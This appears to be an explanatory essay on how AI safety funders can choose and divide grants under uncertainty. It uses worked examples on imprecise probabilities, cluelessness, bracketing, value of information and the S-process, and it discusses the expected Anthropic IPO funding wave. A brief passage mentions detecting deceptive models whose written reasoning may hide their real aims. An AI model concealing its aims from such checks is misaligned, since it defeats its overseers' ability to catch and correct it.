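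The usual model replaces the single probability with the set of all probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. Philosophers sometimes picture this set as a committee in which each member holds an exact probability. An option then has a range of expected values, one for each member.

Not everyone accepts the model. John Broome has advised climate policymakers to settle on a best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value anyway. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes the main worry about this advice, that the best policy under that guess may be terrible under other probabilities the evidence doesn't exclude.

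Suppose the funder's evidence is consistent with any probability of fast progress between 0.3 and 0.7. She has already combined her criteria into one overall value for each project and dropped the fellowship because evaluations dominate it.

| Investment | Value if progress is fast | Value if slow | Expected value at 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 100 | 73 | 55 | 37 |
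| Evaluations | 60 | 40 | 46 | 50 | 54 |
| Security of model weights | 80 | 30 | 45 | 55 | 65 |

Interpretability has the highest expected value when the probability is below 0.5, and weight security does when it is above 0.5, so evaluations are never the best option. But neither of the other two is better than evaluations at every probability. Evaluations have a higher expected value than weight security when the probability is below one third, and a higher expected value than interpretability when it is above about 0.55.

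### Rules that leave several options open

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, uses a small numerical example to show how they differ. Two of them often leave more than one option permissible:

- **E-admissibility** permits an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set. Here it permits interpretability and weight security.
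- **Maximality** permits an option unless some single rival has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Here it permits all three projects.

Maximality applies the idea of a maximal option, one that no alternative beats, to ranges of probability. The two rules always agree when there are only two options. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) tentatively favours maximality because it doesn't rank one option above another when different probabilities in the range would rank them differently.

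The main objection to maximality is that it permits options like evaluations, which no probability in the set recommends. Elliott Thornley sharpened this objection in an essay that won a contest on the subject in August 2026. As Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report, he uses the fact that under standard assumptions some random mixture of the other options beats any option that is never best. If the funder picks interpretability with a probability of one quarter and weight security with three quarters, she can expect 62.5 points under fast progress and 47.5 under slow progress. Evaluations offer only 60 and 40. (Splitting the budget in the same proportions gives the same figures if each project's benefit is proportional to its funding.)

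Jesse Clifton, one of the contest's judges, doubts that someone with imprecise probabilities has to prefer such a lottery. But a funder willing to use one or split her budget has a good reason to drop evaluations here.

Maximality also depends heavily on where the probability range ends. It keeps evaluations only because the range extends below one third. If the range started at 0.35, weight security would be better than evaluations at every probability in it, and maximality would exclude evaluations, although no evidence distinguishes 0.30 from 0.35. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, therefore proposes degrees of preference. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by half the sum of their widths. Weight security ranges from 45 to 65 and evaluations from 46 to 54, so the degree of preference for weight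 security over evaluations is (55 − 50) ÷ (10 + 4) = 0.36. For interpretability over evaluations, it is 0.23.

The formula avoids the sudden change at one third, but in this example the midpoints are the expected values at a probability of 0.5, so the funder would get the same order from a best guess of 50%. Clifton also objects that the edges of a realistic range are too fuzzy to yield even a degree.

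E-admissibility excludes evaluations, but it lets a single probability justify a choice. A project that is best if the probability is exactly 0.3 and disastrous everywhere else in the range would still be permissible. Oddly, the rule also permits evaluations when the only alternative is either interpretability or weight security, but not when both are available.

Both rules can let a funder give up a sure gain. In an example from Adam Elga, adapted to her range, she is offered two bets in succession. The first pays $15 if progress is slow and costs $10 if it is fast. The second pays $15 if progress is fast and costs $10 if it is slow. Accepting both guarantees $5. But refusing the first bet has a higher expected value than accepting it if the probability of fast progress is above 0.6, and the same is true of the second if the probability is below 0.4. The rules therefore permit each refusal,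 so she may refuse both and lose the guaranteed $5. She can avoid this by planning the two choices together.

### Worst cases and regret

Maximin selects the option with the best worst outcome. Evaluations rank first because they guarantee at least 40 points, compared with 30 for weight security and 10 for interpretability. Γ-maximin, a version for imprecise probabilities, compares the options by their lowest expected values in the range. Evaluations rank first again, but by only 46 to 45 over weight security.

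One objection is that maximin is too pessimistic. If interpretability were worth 39 points under fast progress and 1,000 under slow progress, maximin would still choose evaluations, because their worst-case value is 40. Mogensen accepts that rationality may permit such pessimism but denies that rationality requires it.

A compromise rule named after Leonid Hurwicz ranks options by a weighted average of their lowest and highest expected values. In the example, weight security overtakes evaluations once the highest value gets more than a twelfth of the weight, and interpretability leads once the highest value gets more than half. The funder would have to choose that weight without any evidence. Mogensen and Thorstad add that both rules ignore an option's expected values between the lowest and the highest.

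An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option available in the same circumstances. Under minimax regret, the decision-maker chooses the option whose largest regret across the possible circumstances is smallest.

| Investment | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Evaluations | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Security of model weights | 0 | 70 | 70 |

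Evaluations rank first here too. This seems a better reason to choose them than their worst case, because it counts both what the funder would miss under slow progress and what she would lose under fast progress.

The problem with regret is that it depends on which options are on the list, as do scores rescaled to fit the projects on offer. If the security team withdraws, the best result under fast progress falls from 80 to 60, so interpretability's largest regret falls from 70 to 50. The largest regret for evaluations is still 60, so interpretability now ranks first.

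### When almost nothing is ruled out

The range from 0.3 to 0.7 still rules out some projects, but wider ranges may rule out hardly any. Hilary Greaves set out this problem in *Cluelessness* (2016), and Mogensen develops it by comparing two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets that save children's lives, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation pays for treats for seriously ill children. Per dollar, the nets do far more immediate good.

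But saving lives also affects the size of later populations, and studies disagree about whether it makes them larger or smaller. A larger population might produce more inventions or more environmental damage, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The long-run effects therefore dominate the comparison, but the evidence about them is very poor. If Make-A-Wish does more good overall under at least one reasonable assignment of probabilities, maximality permits giving to either charity.

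This problem also affects AI safety, even though its supporters often choose it for its long-run effects. Mogensen argues that there is no good evidence that efforts to shape the far future achieve their aims, and that none is on the way. Some of these efforts may backfire. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) repeats Simon Friederich's warnings that research on new pathogens could enable biological weapons, and that drawing attention to catastrophic risks could show malicious people how to cause harm.

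Suppose each project in the example could also add 1,000 points to the long-run future or subtract 1,000, and the evidence is consistent with any probability of the good result from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected long-run effect then lies between −200 and +200. If the probabilities for different projects can vary separately, this uncertainty outweighs every difference in the table, so maximality permits choosing any of the three projects or the fellowship, or leaving the $10 million in the bank.

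The argument requires a wide range of probabilities, and Mogensen concedes that he can't prove the range must be that wide. Philosophers have no accepted theory of how evidence determines such a range, so he relies on intuition and puts the burden of proof on those who disagree. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

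One reply is to estimate everything as well as possible and choose the option with the highest expected value. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) quotes Greaves, who thinks this "sceptical response" may turn out to be correct but that alternatives are worth exploring. Mogensen calls it naive because it assumes precise probabilities when it is doubtful that they are justified.

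Another reply is that reasonable ranges of probabilities are narrower. Greaves and William MacAskill argue that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one under which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident, because people know they are unaware of many ways the future could go and there is no principled method for deciding how much probability to reserve for those possibilities.

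Neither side can settle the matter for all projects, because some have much clearer effects than others. A funder can at least ask how each project might backfire, and whether the evidence for its benefit also makes the harm less likely. Securing model weights, for example, seems less likely to create a new danger than publishing a detailed test of how well a model designs pathogens.

### Bracketing the effects nobody can judge

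Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, which means basing a choice on the effects one can judge and setting aside the rest. In their version of the charity case, bed nets are worth 10 to a child now, a wish is worth 1, and the future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% with a wish and anywhere from 30% to 80% with nets. The total expected value is therefore 6 for the wish and anywhere from −60 to 15 for the nets, so neither option is better under every probability. Bracketing sets aside the future and compares only 10 with 1, which favors the nets.

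There are two versions of the procedure. Bottom-up bracketing compares the options for each beneficiary separately, ignores the beneficiaries for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. This can lead to a choice that is certain to do less good. Suppose one grant gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 to either Ben or Carla, depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown. A second grant gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Carla the first would leave out. The first grant always provides 11 units in total, and the second always provides 20. But because it is unclear which grant is better for Ben or for Carla, bottom-up bracketing ignores them both and picks the first grant for Ann's 1 unit.

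Top-down bracketing instead uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear. Here the largest group is all three people, for whom the second grant is better. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version. Impartial Partially (2026) defends the bottom-up version in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a contest essay published under a pseudonym. DiGiovanni, who judged the contest and co-wrote the bracketing paper, summarises the defence as the claim that altruistic reasons come from individual people, so a verdict about a group shouldn't override them. That view is coherent but hard to recommend to a funder who wants to do the most good, because she would knowingly choose the smaller total.

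Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Kollin and colleagues respond with an extended rule for series of choices that excludes any plan ending in a sure loss.

Bracketing could restore the comparison in the table by removing the uncertain long-run effects of up to 200 points either way. But it also removes much of the usual argument for AI safety work. Kollin and colleagues expect bracketing to favour work with near-term benefits, because people are generally more clueless about the far future. A funder who brackets the far future could still value preventing attacks next year, or preventing a loss of control that would kill people now alive, if she isn't also clueless about those effects.

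It is also unclear which effects to bracket. DiGiovanni notes that bed nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so even if we knew whether each person benefits, we may not know whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The contest attracted 76 essays, and according to Aldred and Tremlett, its three judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, had not significantly changed their minds. All three had already published arguments that cluelessness is a serious problem, so their unchanged views are weak evidence that the replies fail.

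### Choosing what is good enough under most assumptions

Analysts who advise on floods, water and climate have a more practical response. Robust decision making, developed at RAND around 2000, uses computer models to test plans against a large number of possible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how David Robalino and Robert Lempert used it to ask whether governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as tax carbon:

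1. They built a model of how many different people and firms choose their energy use.
2. They picked three policies: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
3. They used data and theory to set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, and a search procedure selected 1,611 combinations of values to represent the rest.
4. They varied the five quantities that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret in every resulting future.
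5. Analysts then search the full range for futures in which the recommended policy fails, and revise the policies if necessary.

The resulting map of conditions showed that the combined policy was preferable when both severe climate damage and certain departures from standard economic assumptions were at least moderately likely. An AI safety funder could make a similar map without a large model. The table above shows that the choice between interpretability and weight security changes at a probability of 0.5, so she can focus the debate on whether the probability is above or below that value.

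These analysts often recommend using robust satisficing to choose a policy from the map. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) define it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. In the example, the funder can measure the share of the range from 0.3 to 0.7 over which each project's expected value is good enough.

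| Expected value that counts as good enough | Interpretability | Evaluations | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 75% | 100% | 95% |
| 50 | 64% | 50% | 75% |
| 60 | 36% | 0% | 25% |

The rule selects a different project at each threshold, so it works best when the funder has an independent reason for her threshold, for example, that it is the least protection that would prevent a disaster.

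Mogensen and Thorstad defend the rule by comparing it to an election in which each probability in the set is a voter. Martin Starr's older domain criterion gives each probability one vote, as in most political elections, which goes to the project that ranks first at that probability. Interpretability and weight security then tie, with half the range each. If a second security team offers a project worth 82 under fast progress and 27 under slow progress, the new project takes the votes between 0.6 and 0.7, and the original security project keeps those between 0.5 and 0.6. Interpretability then wins because the two security projects split the vote.

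Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which voters support every candidate they find acceptable. At a threshold of 50, the original security project remains acceptable across 75% of the range and still wins. This protection requires a fixed threshold, but analysts who use robust decision making usually define "good enough" as low regret, which depends on the list of options. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute standard. They add that an outcome can be catastrophic without being much worse than the best alternative. A planet that can no longer support life would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

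A harder problem is that measuring shares of a range looks like assigning probabilities to probabilities. If the funder considers every value between 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely to be correct, her overall probability of fast progress is 0.5, and she could have maximised expected value from the start. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the share need not be a probability, because on one view no value in the range is correct, and the range itself is the right response to the evidence. They admit that this reply doesn't suit analysts who call probabilities unknown, since that implies a correct one exists.

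Their defence also shows only that approval voting beats one rival, and they acknowledge that some other voting rule without a threshold might be better still. There is no evidence that robust satisficing leads to better long-term results, since the results of such decisions are still far off. For a funder, the method seems more useful for finding out which assumptions her choice depends on than for making the choice.

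### Paying for information first

Weirich notes that reflection can't make up for missing information. A funder whose range of probabilities leaves her undecided may do better to spend money on narrowing it. The value of information is the expected value of the best choice after seeing a result, minus the expected value of the best choice now:

VOI = E[maxₐ E(value of *a* | result)] − maxₐ E(value of *a*).

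The first term averages over the possible results, and the cost of getting the information must be subtracted from the total. In the example, a perfect forecast would let the funder choose weight security (80) under fast progress and interpretability (100) under slow progress. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, this averages 90, which is 35 more than the 55 she can expect now. A study that is right 80% of the time, whether progress is fast or slow, is worth less.

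| Probability of fast progress | Best choice now | With a perfect forecast | With an 80% accurate study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73 | 94 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 90 | 76 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 86 | 72 |

The 80% accurate study adds between 7 and 21 points across her range of probabilities. If it costs $1 million of her $10 million, and this reduces each project's value by a tenth, she is about 13 points better off at 0.5 but very slightly worse off at 0.3 and 0.7. A study that is right only 60% of the time adds nothing at either end of the range, even if it is free, because she would make the same choice whatever it found.

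Buying information first is therefore the better investment when a realistic result could change the choice and the gain is worth more than the money and time the study takes. Time may matter more than money in AI safety. Suppose waiting for a perfect forecast halves what every project achieves under fast progress. Waiting then gains 15 points at a probability of 0.5 but loses 7 at 0.7, and it breaks even at about 0.64. Her range spans that value, so under maximality she may either wait or act now. She can sometimes avoid choosing between the two by funding a small part of the leading project while the study runs.

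The decision rule also affects what information is worth. Mogensen reports Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele's result that Γ-maximin can require someone to pay to avoid free information. This can happen because new evidence may widen the range of probabilities and so lower the worst expected value. A funder who refuses free evidence for that reason should probably change the rule.

Gathering information helps least with the long-run effects that cause cluelessness, because no study this decade will observe them. It can help more with nearer-term questions, such as whether a security measure stops skilled attackers or whether an interpretability tool detects planted deception. A pilot that answers one of these questions for a few hundred thousand dollars may be a better first grant than any of the $10 million projects.

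## How can people who disagree divide one budget?

A funder who has ranked her projects knows which one should get the first grant, but not when to stop funding it and move to the next. Suppose she has $30 million, and successive grants of $10 million would be worth these points:

| | First grant | Second grant | Third grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Evaluations | 50 | 45 | 20 |

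A first $10 million grant achieves the most if it goes to interpretability, but giving interpretability all $30 million achieves only 100 points. If she gives each $10 million to the project that would gain most from it, interpretability gets one grant and evaluations get two, for a total of 60 + 50 + 45 = 155 points.

A marginal value function gives the value of each additional dollar spent on a project. If every project's function slopes downwards, a funder can find the best budget by giving each grant in turn to the project where it adds the most value. This method can fail badly if one of the functions rises. Suppose the budget covers three grants, and a secure data centre would gain 5 points of value from the first, 5 from the second, and 170 from the third, which pays for the locks. Giving it the whole budget would achieve 180 points, but a funder choosing one grant at a time would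 never start it if other projects offered more than 5 points for each grant.

### Projects that affect one another

Adding up separate values also fails when projects are substitutes or complements. Suppose one evaluations team is worth 60 points alone, a second team that tests models for the same skills is worth 55, and securing model weights is worth 50. The two teams would mostly find the same things, so together they are worth only 85. The first team and security are worth 120 together, 10 more than their sum, because a developer that knows its model is dangerous makes better use of the security. The two top-ranked projects are therefore a worse purchase than the first and the third.

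Projects can also share a cause of failure. Two methods of detecting deceptive models might each have a 50% chance of working. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 75%. If both depend entirely on whether a model's written reasoning reveals its real aims, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 50%. This shared risk matters when one success is enough. If the benefits add up, the expected total is the same in both cases.

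### Which projects belong in every good portfolio?

In 2007, Juuso Liesiö, Pekka Mild and Ahti Salo published robust portfolio modelling, a method for choosing a set of projects when people dispute the weights. It has four steps:

1. List every set of projects that the budget can pay for.
2. Add up the weighted scores of the projects in each set.
3. Remove any set if another is at least as good under every weighting the committee allows, and better under at least one.
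4. Count the share of the remaining sets that contain each project.

A project that appears in all the remaining sets is a core project, and the committee can fund it without further argument. It can reject projects that appear in none, and spend its time on those that appear in only some.

With $20 million, the funder can buy two of her four original projects, so she has six pairs to consider. If she puts no limits on the weights, four pairs remain: evaluations with each of the other three projects, and interpretability with weight security. No project is in all four. If she adopts the committee's earlier limits, which put the weight on misuse between 40% and 50%, three pairs remain, and all of them include evaluations.

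The committee can therefore fund evaluations now, because tighter limits can only rule out more pairs. If its members later agree that misuse deserves at least 45%, the only pair left will be evaluations and weight security, which settles the second grant too.

Before that agreement, the fellowship is still a possible partner for evaluations because neither interpretability nor weight security beats it under *every* allowed weighting, even though no allowed weighting makes the fellowship the best partner. Maximality permitted evaluations for the same reason when the probabilities were unknown.

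The basic method assumes that the value of a set of projects is the sum of their individual scores, which is wrong when projects are substitutes or complements. In 2008, its inventors extended it to projects that affect one another and to uncertain costs. Long lists require an efficient algorithm, since 40 applications can form more than a trillion sets. Most importantly, the committee still has to agree on some limits for the weights. If it can't, each member can direct part of the money.

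### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides money in this way. Its main funder, Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, developed the fund's "S-process" with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. The S stands for simulation because participants use an app that simulates the grants their opinions would produce, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

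Each grant evaluator, called a recommender, draws marginal value functions for the applications. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much he values each further dollar that each one directs. The app then calculates who would fund what. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, describes the rule as everyone taking turns to give to the best opportunity left on their own curves. When one recommender funds an applicant, the others therefore move further along their own curves for that applicant.

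The recommenders discuss the simulated grants and revise their curves over a series of meetings. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has them use approval voting to choose the topics for discussion. At the end, the funder can adjust the amounts and make grants that the process did not recommend.

Suppose a funder has $6 million and two recommenders, Ana and Ben, who value successive grants of $1 million as follows:

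| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10, 8, 5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Evaluations | 7, 4, 1 | 8, 5, 2 |
| Security of model weights | 2, 1, 0 | 9, 7, 4 |

The funder values the successive millions that Ana directs at 10, 8 and 6, and those that Ben directs at 9, 7 and 5. Taking these in order from the highest, Ana and Ben alternate:

| Turn | Recommender | Grant of $1 million to | Value to the recommender |
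|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | interpretability | 10 |
| 2 | Ben | weight security | 9 |
| 3 | Ana | interpretability | 8 |
| 4 | Ben | evaluations | 8 |
| 5 | Ana | interpretability | 5 |
| 6 | Ben | weight security | 7 |

Interpretability gets $3 million, weight security $2 million and evaluations $1 million. Ana would have chosen evaluations on her last turn if Ben hadn't already paid for the first million, which was worth 7 to her. A second million is worth only 4 to her, so she returns to interpretability.

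The funder compares Ana and Ben when he draws his own curves, but the rule never compares Ana's points with Ben's. Ana uses her points only to choose among projects, so doubling them all would not change any grant.

Ben can gain by understating how much he values evaluations. If he rates the first million for evaluations at 6 instead of 8, he gives to weight security on turn 4, and Ana then pays for evaluations herself. On his last turn, he adds a second million to evaluations. By his true values, the six grants are worth 30 points instead of 25. Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender in four rounds, concedes that people can game the system somewhat, but says they can't do it without being obvious. That protection depends on colleagues looking at each other's curves and on the funder trusting Ben less next year.

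### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had twelve recommenders in its 2025 round, six in a Main Track and three each in a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. SFF created the two smaller tracks in 2024 for values it considers crucial, and gave them separate recommenders (SFF, *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information*, 2026). Freedom means avoiding concentrations of authority, and fairness means using AI to empower people who have little power. Recommenders in any track may fund any eligible application.

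A simulated thirteenth participant, the synthetic mean recommender, uses the average of everyone's curves. In the example with Ana and Ben, it would give each of the three projects $2 million. The average depends on the size of people's numbers, so if Ana doubled hers, the synthetic recommender would give $3 million to interpretability, $2 million to evaluations and $1 million to weight security. SFF therefore scales the curves to give each recommender equal influence.

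The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) give these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Recommended by | 2024 | 2025, estimated beforehand | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 11.78 | 6–12 | 14.97 |
| Freedom Track | 3.29 | 2–4 | 13.99 |
| Fairness Track | 2.26 | 2–4 | 1.80 |
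| Synthetic mean | 1.69 | none given | 3.58 |
| Total | 19.01 | 10–20 | 34.33 |

No track has a fixed share of the money. The Freedom Track's recommenders directed 41% of it in 2025, up from 17% the year before, while the Fairness Track's share fell from 12% to 5%. Many of the Freedom Track's grants went to organisations that hadn't applied under that heading, so the three tracks are better understood as three panels of recommenders than as three causes.

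A grant can depend heavily on one panel's enthusiasm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, got $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, got $1,423,000 from the Main Track and $77,000 from the Freedom Track. The safety research group FAR AI got lukewarm support from every track, at most $170,000 each, but the synthetic mean added $676,000.

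SFF says its S-process favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everyone finds acceptable. Ovelle Bio, for example, got $667,000 even though at least two recommenders publicly disowned the grant. This approach suits research, where a good idea may look strange to most experts. It is riskier for projects that could do harm, because recommenders who object have no veto and can only argue or appeal to the funder.

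About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, which recipients can claim only by raising money elsewhere. FAR AI's pledge of $719,000 pays 25 cents for each outside dollar, so FAR AI has to raise almost $2.9 million to claim the full amount. The algorithm gave applicants who accepted such terms a boost by also counting the effect of the outside money. That is fair if the pledge brings in new donations, but it overstates the benefit if donors would have given the money to another safety group anyway.

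For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. It kept the three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million each for the first two and a similar sum for the third.

Recommenders in the S-process still need exchange rates between unlike benefits, but each of the twelve applies their own, and they don't have to agree on the rates first. Mowshowitz found it hard to make the value of one dollar reflect many conflicting considerations at once, and saw no way around it.

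### Fixed shares for each worldview

Ana and Ben can share a budget because the funder above them decides how far to trust each. A board of equals has no such person. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and a board of 20. Eleven members care most about loss of control and nine care most about misuse. Each camp has its own worldview, a set of moral and empirical beliefs that leads to its own ranking, and each values spending the whole budget on one project as follows:

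| All $100 million spent on | Value to the control camp | Value to the misuse camp |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 100 | 0 |
| Security of model weights | 0 | 100 |
| Evaluations | 70 | 70 |

Each column has its own scale, so 100 points for one camp can't be compared with 100 for the other. Value is proportional to spending.

Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016), written when he led Open Philanthropy, proposed putting substantial resources behind each worldview that a funder finds highly plausible. One reason is that spending more on any one worldview brings diminishing returns. Another is that a funder who works in several fields will know more if she later changes her mind.

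The simplest way to divide the budget is to give each camp a fixed share, so that nobody has to compare values between the camps. If shares are proportional to votes, the control camp spends $55 million on interpretability and gets 55 points, and the misuse camp spends $45 million on weight security and gets 45 points.

Fixed shares can leave both camps worse off than they need to be. If the camps had pooled the budget and spent it all on evaluations, each would have got 70 points. Neither would choose evaluations with its own share, because it gets only 0.7 points per million dollars from them, compared with 1 point from its favourite project. The S-process can have the same problem when recommenders spend their money separately. Using the synthetic mean would lead the camps to fund evaluations here, because evaluations average 70 points across the two camps and the other projects average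 50.

The shares are also hard to justify. A board could base them on votes, on how convincing it finds each worldview, or on how many good grants each camp can find, and these may give very different answers. In 2018, Karnofsky suggested that a funder depart from the division when a modest sacrifice by one worldview's standards would achieve an unusually large amount of good by another's. This recovers some of the lost trades, but the funder must judge what counts as modest or unusually large on each scale.

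### Votes, delegates and bargains

William MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016) is about one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Some theories only rank options and don't measure how much better one is than another. He proposes the Borda count, in which an option gets a point for each option it ranks above under a theory, and those points are weighted by the person's confidence in that theory. A board can use its members' rankings in place of the theories' rankings.

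The control camp's 11 members rank interpretability first, evaluations second and weight security last, and the misuse camp's nine members rank them in reverse. With two points for first place and one for second, interpretability gets 11 × 2 = 22 points, evaluations get 11 + 9 = 20, and weight security gets 9 × 2 = 18. The whole budget goes to interpretability, and the misuse camp gets nothing it wants. The result would be the same if evaluations were worth 99 points to each camp, because the count uses only the order of the options, not how much more a camp values one than another.

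Its main weakness is that adding a similar option can change the winner, the kind of problem Arrow's theorem leads one to expect. Suppose a second security team submits a slightly worse version of the first team's proposal, and both camps rank it just below the original. Weight security now gets 11 × 1 + 9 × 3 = 38 points, ahead of interpretability with 33 and evaluations with 31. MacAskill's later work reduces the problem by giving near-duplicates a joint weight, but someone has to decide which proposals are near-duplicates.

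The Borda count also picks one option rather than dividing a budget. To use it for a budget, the board would have to rank the possible divisions, and there are already 66 with three projects and steps of $10 million.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, 2021) allows for compromise by imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The control camp's 11 delegates can't ignore the other nine, as they could under ordinary majority rule, because the nine would still have a 45% chance of deciding everything.

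If the camps don't cooperate, the control camp can expect 55 points and the misuse camp 45. Both prefer the certain 70 points they would each get from evaluations, so all 20 delegates have reason to vote for evaluations. This requires each camp to compare a gamble with a sure result on its own scale, but nobody has to compare one camp's scale with the other's.

The delegates are imaginary, and the theory doesn't fully determine what they would agree on. With dozens of projects and several camps, two honest people could predict quite different deals. If the delegates failed to agree, a lottery would allocate $100 million, and few boards could defend that to the losing side.

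Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use a formula to predict the deal. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the division that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^0.55 × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^0.45,

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values to the two camps, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they would get if talks failed, and the exponents are their shares of influence. Multiplying one camp's scores by ten multiplies every product by the same factor, so it doesn't change which division is best. Again, no one has to compare the camps' scales.

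If the money goes unspent when the camps fail to agree, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are zero. The product is then about 50 for the fixed shares and 70 for spending everything on evaluations, and no other division gives a higher product. If evaluations weren't available, the best division would be $55 million for interpretability and $45 million for weight security. The formula therefore gives the same division as fixed shares when the camps have nothing to trade.

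The split depends on what happens if talks fail. Suppose evaluations aren't available and half the budget would go to interpretability by default, perhaps because an earlier board promised it. The control camp would then get 50 points even without a deal, and the formula gives interpretability $77.5 million instead of $55 million. One person torn between two worldviews has no talks that could fail, so her choice of *d*₁ and *d*₂ is partly arbitrary. The split also depends on whether the camps bargain over each grant separately or over the whole budget, since they can trade a loss on one grant for a gain on another only if they negotiate both together.

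A real board could sensibly agree on fixed shares as the fallback, then look for changes that both camps prefer. The fallback supplies the missing *d*₁ and *d*₂, which here are 55 and 45 points. With these values, the formula still puts the whole budget into evaluations, which gives the camps 15 and 25 points more than the fallback. The shares remain somewhat arbitrary, but they matter less once the camps can trade.

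### More money than grantmakers can spend well

The budgets may soon grow quickly. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price.

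Little of this money is available yet. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Before the offering, the adviser Ben Morton Wright said in Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* that he saw no hard evidence of billions being committed. The projections also cover all philanthropy, and much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare.

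If even 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would have another $2 billion a year, which would strain the people who choose its grants. Coefficient estimates that a new grantmaker directs about $30 million in the first year, so spending the extra money would take about 67 more grantmakers.

SFF's recommenders are already overstretched. Mowshowitz says that they dealt with more than 200 applications in 2026, while the fund asks them for about 30 hours of work, or about nine minutes per application before any meetings. He spent much longer than that and still felt short of time. But he would also have been happy for his choices to receive far more money than the round had, and he had already written in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) that many good applicants were outgrowing SFF's funds. So one funder can be short of evaluators while another is short of money,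 and moving money between them could help immediately.

Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026, opens the S-process to many funders. Funders can follow any evaluator or choose grants themselves, and they split the cost of projects that several of them want. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field. They receive 2% of the money they direct, so they would together receive $400,000 if they directed all of a $20 million round. The fee should attract more evaluators, but it also rewards them for being popular with funders, whether or not their judgments are right.

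There may also be too few organisations to fund. In *The Flood*, Leicht counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in Washington, most of which think alike about tactics. He warns that pouring money into them could provoke a backlash against the whole cause. The marginal value of funding them may therefore fall below zero. Coefficient is trying to create more options through Project Tailwind. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that the project offers founders of new safety organisations up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build it at scale.

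### Spending now or later

Smaller donors have a reason to give before the expected wave of donations arrives. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes an argument by Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, that a dollar given now is worth more to a charity if that charity will receive much more money next year.

The size of the effect depends on how fast returns diminish. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the field's total spending, which will rise from $1 billion this year to $3 billion next year. A dollar then does three times as much good this year as next, so a donor who waits must triple her money to do the same amount of good. But if the number of good projects also triples, the advantage disappears. Kaufman's argument is therefore strongest for a donor who knows of a good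 project that is short of money today, and weakest for one who would have to fund something mediocre to meet a deadline.

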